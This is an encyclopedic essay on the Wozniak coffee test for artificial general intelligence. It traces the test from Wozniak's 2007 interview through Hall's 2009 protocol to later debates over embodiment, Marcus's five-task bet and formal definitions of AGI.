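# The Wozniak coffee test for artificial general intelligence

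## What Steve Wozniak said about robots and coffee in 2007

The coffee test, or Wozniak test, is a proposed test for artificial general intelligence. A machine passes if it can enter a home it has never seen and make a cup of coffee there without physical help. The test is named after Steve Wozniak, the engineer who founded Apple with Steve Jobs in 1976. In an interview in July 2007, Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make a cup of coffee and that artificial intelligence would never arrive. Other people turned the coffee remark into a test two years later.

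Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, including tasks new to it, though researchers dispute the exact definition. They usually contrast it with narrow AI, which is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) give Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, as their classic example. Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to anything except chess without substantial reprogramming. They also criticize Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, for this limitation. Moving Watson to insurance or call-centre work would take so much reprogramming that they compare it to performing brain surgery on a person who faces a new sort of task.

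It is hard to measure whether a machine can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person can, so people look for an operational definition, which replaces a vague concept with a procedure anyone can carry out and score. The coffee test is an attempt at this, in which the examiner sends a robot into a house and checks whether it makes coffee.

People who cite the coffee test often confuse two claims. The first is that passing is *sufficient* for general intelligence, meaning that any machine that passes is generally intelligent. A single-purpose coffee robot that passed would refute it. The second is that passing is *necessary*, so a machine that cannot pass is not generally intelligent. The obvious counterexample would be a brilliant machine with no arms.

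### The interview

Wozniak gave the interview to *IDG Now!*, a Brazilian technology magazine, and *PC World* ran an English version on 19 July 2007. Four days later, a British blog post, Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), quoted long passages to attack them. The quotations below use the text in that post.

The interviewer asked whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, and Wozniak said it was, but very slowly. He pointed to walking robots and said human walking was still almost impossible to copy. He said each robot would do one thing well, but "we never will see a robot that makes a ..."

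Vending machines had made coffee for decades by then, so Wozniak must have meant something more. In the steps he listed, the robot walks to a house using some kind of vision system, steps around things, opens the door properly, goes the wrong way and comes back, finds the kitchen, and detects "what might be a coffee machine". The quoted list trails off there, before the robot has touched any coffee. Wozniak saw nearly all of the difficulty in getting around a place the robot does not know, and he treated the wrong turn as an ordinary part of the job. The word "unfamiliar" comes from the blogger's description of the task and does not appear in the passages the post quotes. Adams and colleagues used it again when they reported that Wozniak had "expressed doubt" about such a robot, which is milder than the original.

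He then explained why he thought the task was out of reach. He said the steps cover "10, 20 years of your lifetime just to learn it", and a computer that did it the same way would have to go through the same learning. "You can't program these things, you have to learn it," he said, and that included watching how other people make coffee. He concluded that "We will never ever have artificial intelligence" and added that a pet is smarter than any computer.

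This argument has a gap. If making coffee draws on skills that take a person many years to acquire, and nobody can write those skills down as a program, then a machine would have to learn them. One still could, unless machines cannot learn such skills, and Wozniak doesn't argue for that in the quoted passages. He may have thought it too obvious to state. The phrase "the same way" also matters, because a robot that came to make coffee some other way would not need the 20 years.

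Wozniak moved from "no robot will make coffee" to "there will be no artificial intelligence", which follows only if making coffee is *necessary* for intelligence. The later test usually infers general intelligence from success at making coffee, which requires that making coffee be *sufficient*. Wozniak's own example of the pet is a problem for his version, because he thought the dog was smarter than any computer, and a dog cannot make coffee either.

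### The reply of 23 July 2007

The blogger granted that a two-legged robot that could fetch beans from a cupboard, boil a kettle and make coffee from scratch was well beyond the technology of the day, but objected to the word "never". The blogger found it much harder to believe that engineers would still be unable to build one in a hundred years, or a thousand.

The blogger replied that Wozniak's figure of 10 to 20 years confused learning with problem-solving, since a visitor can find the kitchen in a strange house in seconds. Most of those years, the blogger argued, go to learning to walk and other basic motor skills, and people who have those skills can learn to make coffee from one demonstration or work it out themselves. This correction is fair, but Wozniak's point has more merit than the blogger allowed, because visitors can find the kitchen so quickly only after years of preparation.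 Adams and colleagues later guessed that a 10-year-old would need about a week of practice in different homes, but that child would already have lived in houses for ten years.

The blogger's second objection was that a robot need not learn to walk as a child does. Humans have to learn because their genes hold no instructions for walking, but an engineer can put the instructions into a robot and it will walk at once. The blogger thought the real obstacle was that people do not understand how they walk. Their knowledge is "inexplicit", meaning that their bodies adjust their legs and react to obstacles, but they cannot consciously turn this into steps for a computer. Once engineers understood the logic of walking, programming it would be fairly easy.

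The blogger cited Deep Blue as evidence. Kasparov had spent a lifetime learning chess, but the computer beat him without learning the game at all. Its programmers learned instead, by studying its mistakes and writing in improvements. The blogger argued that this method would work for a task of any complexity, "as long as we can fully understand the problem in advance."

The argument depends almost entirely on that condition. Chess meets it because the board and the rules are the same every time, but a stranger's kitchen does not clearly meet it, because the programmer cannot know where the cups are or what sort of machine is on the counter. The Foresight Institute's 2009 post *AGI Roadmap meeting*, which turned the remark into a test, sided with Wozniak, saying that learning from example and practice would almost certainly be necessary.

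Later machine learning supported Wozniak on this point but disproved his larger claim that a robot would never make a cup of coffee. Engineers mostly got robots to handle household objects by recording people doing the task and training neural networks to turn camera images into movements, rather than by working out the logic first and writing it down. This is similar to watching how other people make coffee. The blogger had correctly seen that people cannot explain their manual skills, but had expected better understanding to solve the problem. Training on demonstrations avoided it, because a person can show a skill without being able to explain it. By January 2024, the company Figure AI had a humanoid robot that could work a pod coffee machine after training on videos of the task. That is much less than the whole errand Wozniak described, but the robot did make a cup of coffee. It also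 didn't need 10 or 20 years to learn, and engineers can copy what one robot has learned into another, which nobody can do with a child. The blogger was therefore right that a machine could skip childhood, even though programming by hand turned out not to be the way to do it.

The post also contains an early form of an objection that people have raised to the coffee test ever since. The blogger distinguished getting around and recognising things, which a dog can do, from creating new knowledge, which only people can do, and regarded the second as the "really tricky problem of genuine AI". On this account, a dog is a specialised machine that follows a program, so engineers could expect to build robots that navigate streets and recognise people and places without solving the tricky problem. If that is right, and if making coffee mostly requires getting around and recognising things, then a robot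 could make coffee in an unfamiliar house and still be narrow AI. The disagreement is about whether making coffee is like playing chess, which seemed to require a general mind until somebody found a way to do it without one.

### Wozniak's later statements

Wozniak did not hold to "never" for long, but he did not settle on another view either. Two months after the interview, on 22 September 2007, Vizard (2007) reported from an event in Tampa, in *Apple Co-Founder Looks to Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, that robotics was one of the technologies that most interested Wozniak. He hoped that robots would follow the personal computer and that owners could easily program them for specific tasks. This seems hard to reconcile with "You can't program these things", unless he meant much smaller tasks than making coffee. In July 2012, according to Wharton Magazine's *Steve Wozniak Talks About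 Entrepreneurship, Innovation and When Robots Will Take Over*, he joked that robots were at least 40 years from world domination.

Wozniak's clearest change of mind came in a talk at Georgia Tech, about a week before The Next Web's *Wozniak on emerging technologies* covered it on 7 February 2013. He named the technologies he saw coming. The first was software that understands what people mean by their sentences, although in the 2007 interview he had doubted that speech would replace the keyboard. He thought self-driving cars were nearly ready and computers "becoming brains" were much further off. Of the latter he said, "I used to think that will never happen." He had thought so because nobody knows how the brain works, and because a computer can do a job while a brain has to figure out how to do it. Now he thought computers would figure that out too.

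Wozniak did not mention coffee in the remarks that The Next Web printed. But his contrast between doing a job and figuring out how to do it is close to the one he drew in 2007 between what engineers can program and what a mind has to learn, so his reversal also applies to the reasoning behind the coffee prediction. The remarks are of little use as a forecast, because he described brain-like computers as both "a lot further off" and "not too far off" in the same answer.

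In 2014 Wozniak again doubted that computers would achieve consciousness, according to MacDailyNews' *Woz has harsh words for Microsoft and the NSA* (2014), which relayed an InfoWorld report on 6 February. In March 2015 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that the future was "scary and very bad for people". ITPro's *Wozniak: AI is bad news for humans* cites the interview for his prediction that machines would eventually think faster than humans and get rid of the slow ones. According to O Globo (2015), which reported the same interview on 24 March, he also wondered whether people would end up as family pets, whereas in 2007 he had used a pet to show how far behind computers were.

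Wozniak brought up coffee again that same week. On 25 March 2015 he gave a keynote at a pair of trade shows in Chicago, where a journalist asked him whether humanoid robots would ever be as common as laptops. Weber (2015) reports in *What Does 'The Woz' Want?* that Wozniak expected to see them in homes and factories in the near future, although voice recognition, gesture recognition and artificial intelligence still needed work. He then challenged some entrepreneur to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee. He said this should be the goal of some 15-year-old inventor.

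Within eight years, Wozniak had gone from treating the errand as impossible to proposing it as a project for a teenager. Weber presents the challenge as light-hearted and mentions no rules or prize. The task is also easier than the one in the test, because an inventor who knew that the house was Wozniak's could map the rooms and program in the position of the coffee machine beforehand. The robot would then again be solving a problem that somebody understands in advance. In Weber's account, Wozniak did not suggest that the winning robot would be intelligent.

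By 25 June 2015, Wozniak no longer feared AI. Fortune (2015) reported him as saying that it would be "hundreds of years" before artificial beings could even replace people. In Business Insider's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says he's not concerned about AI anymore*, he gave a reason that recalls his 2007 remarks. He said faster chips would not make machines think like a human, because machines cannot ask themselves what to do next and what approach might work. At a financial technology conference in 2017 or later, he traced this doubt to his youth. Cocheo's *“The Woz” on our technological lives* recounts Wozniak's memory of an early demonstration in which a computer put a blue ball into a blue box, which he dismissed at the time as a machine following rules.

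In 2026 Wozniak was still unpersuaded, but his reason had changed. In Pictet Asset Management's *Technology legend Steve Wozniak surveys the IT landscape*, he says that "computers are calculators" and that the "A" in AI is correct but the thing "isn't intelligent". He describes a machine that plays the same game nine billion times and then beats people at chess, so it improves through practice, unlike Deep Blue in the blogger's account. In 2007 he had said a machine would have to learn, and assumed it could not. He now accepted that machines learn, but would not call them intelligent without an emotional side. A robot could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen without having one, so Wozniak would presumably reject the test that carries his name, at least as a sufficient condition for intelligence.

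## How the remark became a test of general intelligence, 2009 to 2013

Wozniak's remark became a test in October 2009, at a workshop at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. The organisers were Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had helped to popularise the term AGI, and Itamar Arel, an engineering professor at the university. They wanted to begin a roadmap for the field, with milestones that researchers with rival theories could all use to judge progress. This was difficult, according to the Foresight Institute, an educational organisation concerned mainly with nanotechnology, because nobody knew how intelligence works, or whether it rests on a few powerful principles or is a huge collection of tricks.

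The participants therefore started from behaviour and looked for tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow program could. The classic candidate was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. According to the Foresight post, the problems with this test are that it sets the bar too high and requires the machine to fool a judge as well as show basic intelligence.

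The post's author offered the "Wozniak Test" as his own proposal. He was probably J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist who had written a book on machine ethics. The workshop's 2012 article repeats the post's description of the test almost word for word, and Hall is the only one of its twelve authors with a Foresight address.

Hall called the task a *pons asinorum* for embodied AGI, meaning general intelligence in a machine with a body. The Latin phrase, "bridge of asses," is the old name for an early theorem in Euclid that weak students could not get past. Getting past it did not mean that a student had mastered geometry. Read this way, passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, and only in machines with bodies, so a brilliant machine with no arms is not a counterexample. Hall went on to argue for a stronger claim.

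### The protocol

The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot must find a doorbell or knocker, or simply knock, then explain itself to the householder and wait to be invited in. Inside, it must find the kitchen, locate the supplies and equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, and will have to ask how the householder takes coffee, but nobody may help it physically.

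Hall's robot has to hold a conversation before it gets inside, whereas Wozniak's opened the door itself. Much of the difficulty Hall described is in the kitchen, which Wozniak's list of steps barely covered.

Hall listed the abilities the robot would need. It needs vision to get around, to recognise objects and perhaps to follow a pointing hand when the householder says which cabinet holds the coffee. It needs to recognise speech, understand it and reply, both on the doorstep and during the questions. It may have to model what the liquid will do and correct its movements as it pours from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup. It also has to plan on very different scales, from the path of its arm to the order of the brewing steps.

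Adams and colleagues added some subtasks that the short description leaves implicit. The robot has to respond sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door, if nobody is home or if the householder doesn't want it inside. When the householder gestures towards the kitchen, it has to work out whether to go ahead or follow. It must not collide with people, furniture or pets. If the coffee equipment is incomplete, it has to judge whether it can go on, since a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator does not.

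Hall thought the major advance would be coordinating all these abilities. Researchers in narrow AI usually studied each ability on a problem they had set up beforehand, such as naming the object in a picture. But a robot in a stranger's house has "to find the problems as well as to solve them". If all the mugs are dirty and in the sink, for example, the robot first has to notice that this is a problem.

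Hall set no time limit for the test, did not say how many houses the robot must visit or how often it must succeed, and named no judge, although the householder presumably decides whether the coffee is right. One success would prove little, because the kitchen might have been an easy one. Hall seems to have had many houses in mind, since he asked what a child would need to succeed in "the vast majority of homes".

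He guessed that a ten-year-old would need a week of practice, but cited no experiment. Adams and colleagues later repeated the figure without his words "I would guess", which turned it into a plain statement. The figure is still useful because it draws attention to how much new practice a learner needs. A robot that needed only a week in a few homes would have started with much more general skill than one that needed recordings from thousands of kitchens. The protocol doesn't measure this difference, because it scores only the visit.

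### Would only a general learner pass?

Hall's argument that passing the test shows generality is about cost. He allowed the builders some shortcuts, such as a database of every coffeemaker on the market. But he argued that writing out the arm movements for each one would be prohibitively expensive, because counters, containers and dispensers vary so much from house to house. He admitted that engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but said it would be much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot. He concluded that the only economical approach was to build a robot with general learning skills, which could then learn "any similar domestic chore".

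A robot with a built-in coffeemaker would not pass, because the protocol requires it to use what it finds in the house. Hall argues that nobody who wanted only coffee would build a robot that could pass.

The coffee test stops being a reliable test of general intelligence when somebody builds a machine just to pass it. If IBM had wanted only good chess moves, it could have hired a grandmaster for far less than Deep Blue cost. It wanted to beat the world champion, and a machine that could only play chess was enough. If the coffee test became famous enough, companies would have the same reason to build a robot that only makes coffee.

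Hall also considered only two kinds of robot, one with hand-coded skills and one that learns in general. A system trained on coffee-making in thousands of kitchens is neither. Nobody has to write out its movements, so the effort Hall's argument relied on isn't needed. The system copes with a new kitchen because the kitchen resembles others in its training. It could pass the test and still be unable to fold a towel. Its makers might train a similar system to fold towels, but then much of the generality would come from the engineers. Adams and colleagues ruled this out in their first requirement for an AGI, that new tasks do not require anyone to reprogram it.

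Even if the argument worked, it would establish only that the robot could learn domestic chores. A machine that could learn to cook, clean and iron might never learn bookkeeping. Hall was making an engineering bet that general learning would turn out to be the easiest way to build a robot that could work in a stranger's kitchen. That was a reasonable bet in 2009, but it does not make passing the test sufficient for general intelligence.

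Goertzel, who had co-organised the workshop, soon gave a reason to expect the opposite. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggest that general intelligence may depend on many components working together. In their simplified example, a system that needs ten components is badly impaired with eight and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They add that components that must cooperate may be harder to build than ones that work alone. If so, a simple special-purpose system would do better at any given task than a half-finished AGI.

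If Goertzel and Wigmore are right, a narrow robot will probably pass the coffee test before any general one does. They said that they had proved nothing. Their hypothesis is also convenient for researchers with few intermediate results to show. They anticipated this suspicion and said they would celebrate a good test of partial progress if anyone found one. The history of chess somewhat supports them, since narrow programs mastered the game before any general one did.

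The natural way to fix the test is to draw the chore from a long list on the day, without telling the builders beforehand, so that a robot trained to make coffee might have to change a bed. Russell Wallace made the basic case for this in the email discussion that Goertzel posted below the essay. He wrote that a single test is of little use because a system can ace it without showing what else it can do, and he proposed a compound test of many tasks. In response to a similar suggestion, Goertzel objected that the winner would depend on how the examiners weighted the tasks.

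Adams and colleagues also recommended using a few dozen related tasks in a setting that the builders do not know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. They saw that builders could game a long list with what they called a "big switch statement", which combines a separate narrow program for each task with a simple selector. They hoped to limit this by including tasks that require learning, so that even the separate programs would have to learn a great deal. Keeping the tasks secret also helps, but only partly, because anyone can guess most household chores.

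Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, proposed in the comments that examiners look at the robot's past. A system that passed the Wozniak test would interest him only if it could show a history of learning skills up to and including coffee-making. Goertzel answered that builders could fake such a history by programming in the finished skill and releasing it in stages. The objection is fair if the builders are dishonest, but with honest records, examiners could use Loosemore's rule to identify the robot that needed thousands of kitchens. The rule also fits well with Hall's week of practice.

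### From a protocol to a sentence

In their 2012 article, Adams and colleagues kept the householder, the questions and the serving of the coffee, but changed the claims about the test. They replaced Hall's *pons asinorum* with a "Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI", which sounds much more like a sufficient condition. They dropped the built-in coffeemaker but kept the conclusion about the only economical approach, and added that the test would be "extremely difficult to cheat". The article therefore claims more than Hall's post, with less support. Its map of the field is more modest, showing the Wozniak test as one of seven scenarios on the way to human-level AGI. The destination on the map is named after Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research.

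Nilsson had proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample list ranged from dishwasher and roofer's helper to paralegal and marriage counsellor. A follow-up post from the Foresight Institute described the Wozniak test as a special case of this, because the list also included housekeeping. However, a machine that can make the coffee may still be unable to do any of the jobs. The follow-up also shortened the task to making coffee "in any randomly-chosen home" and did not mention conversation.

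Goertzel and Wigmore's 2011 essay contains the short version that spread. The robot has to go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee, which includes identifying the machine, working out what the buttons do and finding the coffee in the cabinet. This version drops the householder, the explanation at the door, the question of taste and the serving. Goertzel and Wigmore listed this "coffee test" as a measure of partial progress, alongside understanding stories and learning video games. They named other tests for the final goal, including Turing's.

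The essay's title question reappeared as a section heading in Goertzel, Iklé and Wigmore's *The Architecture of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2012), a chapter in Wang and Goertzel's collection *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The short version reached a wider audience through *What is AGI?* (2013), a post by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He attributed the test to "Goertzel et al. (2012)" and quoted it in the same words as the 2011 essay.

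Muehlhauser was answering people who said that AGI was too ill-defined to discuss. He offered four operational definitions in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty, with the coffee test second, after a version of the Turing test. This made a test of partial progress into a possible definition of AGI. Muehlhauser wrote only that "perhaps we should consider" a robot that passed it generally intelligent, and he preferred Nilsson's test. He also warned that earlier milestones had disappointed people. Leading researchers in the 1950s expected a successful chess machine to reveal the core of human intellect. Google's self-driving car might have looked like AGI to a scientist of the 1960s, but it relied on precise maps Google had made beforehand. The coffee test rules out a map of the house, but not training on many similar houses.

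Credit for the test also shifted from Goertzel to Wozniak. Muehlhauser mentioned Wozniak only in a note, as the inspiration, and online lists still named Goertzel in early 2016. By November 2019, a copy of Wikipedia's list, *Possible explanations for the slow progress of AI research* (2019), named Wozniak as the author. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* more carefully uses the phrase "often attributed to". The mistake is understandable because people had called it the Wozniak test since 2009, and a name in brackets looks like an author's. Credits in such lists are unreliable anyway. The 2019 copy credits a furniture-assembly test to Tony Severyns, while a 2024 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* credits it to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

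The 2019 wording also made the kitchen simpler. The robot finds the machine, the coffee and a mug, adds water and brews "by pushing the proper buttons", whereas Hall's robot might have found only a percolator. The later description does not require the robot to talk to anyone.

### The tests listed beside it

Two other tests usually appear in these lists. In Goertzel's robot college student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes the way human students do and earns a degree. In the flat-pack furniture test, a machine unpacks a piece of furniture, reads the instructions and assembles it with all the fixtures in place.

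| Test | Body needed | Breadth | Who judges | How builders could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | No | Any topic that comes up in conversation | People who talk to the machine | Give it a persona that excuses its mistakes |
| Coffee test, 2009 protocol | Yes | One chore, with conversation and an unknown house | Not stated; the householder for taste | Train it on thousands of kitchens |
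| Robot college student | Yes, if it must attend classes | A whole degree | The university, as for any student | Prepare it only for the exams |
| Employment test | For many of the jobs | Most kinds of paid work | Not settled; perhaps vocational examiners | Build a separate program for each job |
| Flat-pack furniture | Yes | One chore, with instructions supplied | Anyone who checks the result | Train it on one maker's catalogue |

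The furniture test is the easiest to score and probably the narrowest. Nilsson's test is the broadest, but someone would have to decide which jobs count. Muehlhauser suggested a vocational exam for each job on an agreed list, but admitted this was a little unfair because he doubted any single human could pass them all.

Nilsson's test, like Hall's, lost detail when others retold it. Wikipedia's list reduced it to doing "an economically important job" as well as a person, so a machine built for one job could pass. The 2024 version adds that AI was already replacing people in fast food and marketing. It also reports that the program Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of judges that it was human in 2014 by imitating a 13-year-old boy, and that language models can pass university exams without attending classes. Muehlhauser had ranked the college test as probably harder than the coffee test, but software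 could pass the exams while a humanoid robot working a pod coffee machine was still news.

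## The dispute over whether general intelligence needs a body, 2022 to 2026

By 2022, AI programs could write passable essays and short pieces of code, but no robot could make coffee in a stranger's house. This gap made it important whether passing the coffee test is *necessary* for general intelligence. If it is, a program that matches people at everything except physical work is still not AGI. The main arguments that the test is necessary are much older than these programs.

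### The case for a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people do not deal with the world by applying rules to facts. There are endless facts about a kitchen, and a program with rules for picking out the relevant ones would need further rules for when to apply those rules. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, with needs and habits, so that a cupboard door already looks like something to open. His argument was mainly about hand-written programs, and it largely does not apply to neural networks that learn from examples. He could still have objected that nothing matters to a network because it has no needs of its own.

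Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, because evolution took far longer to produce animals that do both well than it then took to add language and expert reasoning. His robots ran layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, that connected the sensors almost directly to the wheels or legs, with no central plan. Brooks also complained that programs which reason about a written description skip the hard part, because whoever wrote the description has already decided what matters in the scene.

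In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each word leads only to more words. He concluded that for symbols to have meaning, some of them must be tied to an ability to pick out real things through the senses. He wanted a "Total Turing Test", in which a machine has to match people at handling objects as well as at talking. The coffee test tests a small part of this.

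These arguments continue in the University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), which holds that physical experience shapes human thinking. But even if Harnad is right, a machine might ground its words through cameras and microphones, without arms. Many current models learn from images and sound as well as text, although people chose and recorded that material. Harnad's argument is therefore a clearer case for giving a machine senses than for requiring it to handle objects, as the coffee test does.

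Moravec's paradox often comes up in the same discussions. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that tasks people find easy can be the hardest for machines, and vice versa. Computers do difficult calculations, but as Scientific American notes, most robots struggle to fold laundry or twist a doorknob. Moravec gave an explanation similar to Brooks's, that evolution has refined seeing and moving for so long that people do both without noticing the difficulty, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels like work.

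The paradox is a good reason to include a task like making coffee in any assessment of AI, because examiners who choose only tasks that people find hard will overrate machines. But it doesn't show that making coffee requires general intelligence. A skill can be hard to build into a machine simply because it evolved over a very long time. Cats, for example, have excellent balance and coordination, and nobody thinks they are generally intelligent.

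### Separating the mind from the hands

The usual reply is that a person who becomes paralysed loses no intelligence. Such a person would fail the coffee test, so failing it cannot show a lack of general intelligence. Defenders of embodiment can answer that the person learned about the world with a working body. That answer is weaker for people born without the use of their limbs, who can grow up with ordinary intelligence, though they still have senses. The answer also changes the claim, because a machine that needs a body only while it is learning could be generally intelligent without one afterwards.

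The test also doesn't show why a robot failed. The robot may not have understood the kitchen, or its gripper may have been too weak, its camera may have steamed up or its battery may have run out.

One way to separate these causes is to have the AI give instructions and a person carry them out. A helper wearing a camera and an earpiece enters an unfamiliar home. The AI sees through the camera, talks to the householder and tells the helper where to go and what to do. The helper may not make suggestions. A paralysed person could pass this version, but the AI still has to find the kitchen, recognise a percolator, ask how the householder takes coffee and notice if all the mugs are dirty.

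It is hard to decide how detailed the instructions must be. If the AI may say "make some coffee", the helper does the whole job. Even with "fill the pot to the line", the helper still chooses the grip, the angle and when to stop. If the AI had to dictate every finger movement, nobody could pour fast enough to finish or stop in time to prevent a spill. A sensible rule would allow instructions about single objects, such as opening a particular drawer. Under that rule, current models that take live video and hold a spoken conversation could probably guide a willing adult through making coffee in many homes, which suggests that this version is much easier than the original.

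The AI could instead drive a remote-controlled robot. Before the test, a human would make coffee by controlling the same robot remotely. Human control disqualifies a run of the ordinary coffee test, but here it would show that the robot's hands, cameras and battery are good enough, so the AI's makers could not blame the hardware if the AI then failed.

The version in which the AI directs a helper does not test its motor control, while the version in which it drives a robot does, and it is not obvious which is right. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's ability to execute an action from its ability to decide which action to attempt, and say the two can be "at least partly decoupled". They are only partly separable in pouring, for example, because the person pouring keeps deciding how far to tilt the pot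 as the cup fills. The software that makes those decisions is not a sensor or a motor, so the paralysis argument does not clearly excuse an AI that lacks it.

### Marcus's five tasks

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist, brought the kitchen back into the debate at the end of May 2022. Elon Musk had just said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it and listed five things that he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029. He arranged them from the easiest for most people to those that need real expertise:

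1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which Marcus described as an extension of Wozniak's benchmark.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
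5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win the bet if AI managed three of the tasks. Within a week of the offer, other people had raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied. In June 2024, Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three.

AI systems have since done most of the tasks on the list. In February 2024, Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model answering questions about a 44-minute silent film, and the model could also process a whole novel at once. AI systems now write programs of more than 10,000 lines from plain instructions. Few human programmers could write that much code without bugs, and whether AI has met the fourth condition depends on how strictly one reads "bug-free".

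The fifth task looked the most demanding, and the evidence for it is the clearest. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Marcus had asked for the conversion of existing proofs, and this one was new, but a system that can help produce a checked proof on that scale has the skill he was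 asking about.

On a reasonable reading, AI has reached Marcus's threshold of three about three years early without cooking, which was on his list but not required. The single-system rule is not much of an obstacle, because the same general-purpose models work with novels, video, code and proofs.

Cooking was in the middle of Marcus's ranking by human difficulty, but machines mastered proofs first, a good example of Moravec's paradox. Forecasters had expected this. In October 2024, forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, gave a 27% chance of success before 2030, compared with 83% for the proofs and 88% for the code.

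A reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that an AGI could fail the cooking task only because it arrived before a sufficiently dexterous robot did. Marcus later made a similar allowance. His bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, left out physical tasks such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus explained that they did not want the result to depend on "unpredictable advances in hardware", and that Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. This is a sensible rule for a bet, but it means Marcus could lose even if no machine had shown the flexibility in the home that he had demanded of Musk.

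### Formal definitions with and without a body

Researchers who tried to define AGI precisely had to decide whether physical tasks counted. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists the coffee test alongside definitions about paid work and cognitive performance.

In *Levels of AGI*, another Google DeepMind proposal, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) discuss the coffee test by name. They treat Marcus's cooking task as a variant of it and note that, unlike most definitions, it requires a robot body. They grade systems by performance and generality, and define a general system as one that handles a wide range of *non-physical* tasks, so a system could reach every level of AGI without any physical ability. To count as "Competent AGI", it must do most non-physical tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult.

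Morris and colleagues think physical skill makes a system more general, but they do not make it a prerequisite for AGI. Their reasons include that most existing definitions concern cognitive tasks and that physical abilities seemed to be lagging behind the rest. They accept that a machine may need experience of the physical world to acquire some kinds of knowledge, but regard this as part of one possible route to AGI. They do require the ability to learn new tasks and to ask a person for help when needed, both of which Hall's robot would have needed in the kitchen.

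Lagging robots are the weakest of these reasons, since a requirement can still be relevant when machines fail to meet it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky still expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. However, Morris and colleagues trace the emphasis on cognitive tasks to the researchers who popularised the term AGI around 2001, well before anyone was promoting language models.

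In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

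| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

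Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". Their scoring rule applies the paralysis argument. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, one standard version of the theory they started from has 16 broad abilities, and they dropped the six physical or sensory ones. Marcus, one of the co-authors, had included a kitchen task in his own list three years earlier.

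The test does not completely separate mind from body, because its speed domain includes moving a pointer quickly and accurately. It can also measure much of what a household robot needs without using a robot. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and a robot with that limitation would gain little from Hall's week of practice in different homes.

Unlike recent frameworks that exclude the body, the one that Burnell and colleagues present as a follow-up to *Levels of AGI* includes motor control. It is part of one of their ten faculties, which covers producing outputs of any kind. They do not specify how much it counts within that faculty, so a system with no motor control might still score well. They say that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking, but leave them out of the detailed list because the senses'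 importance for intelligence is unclear.

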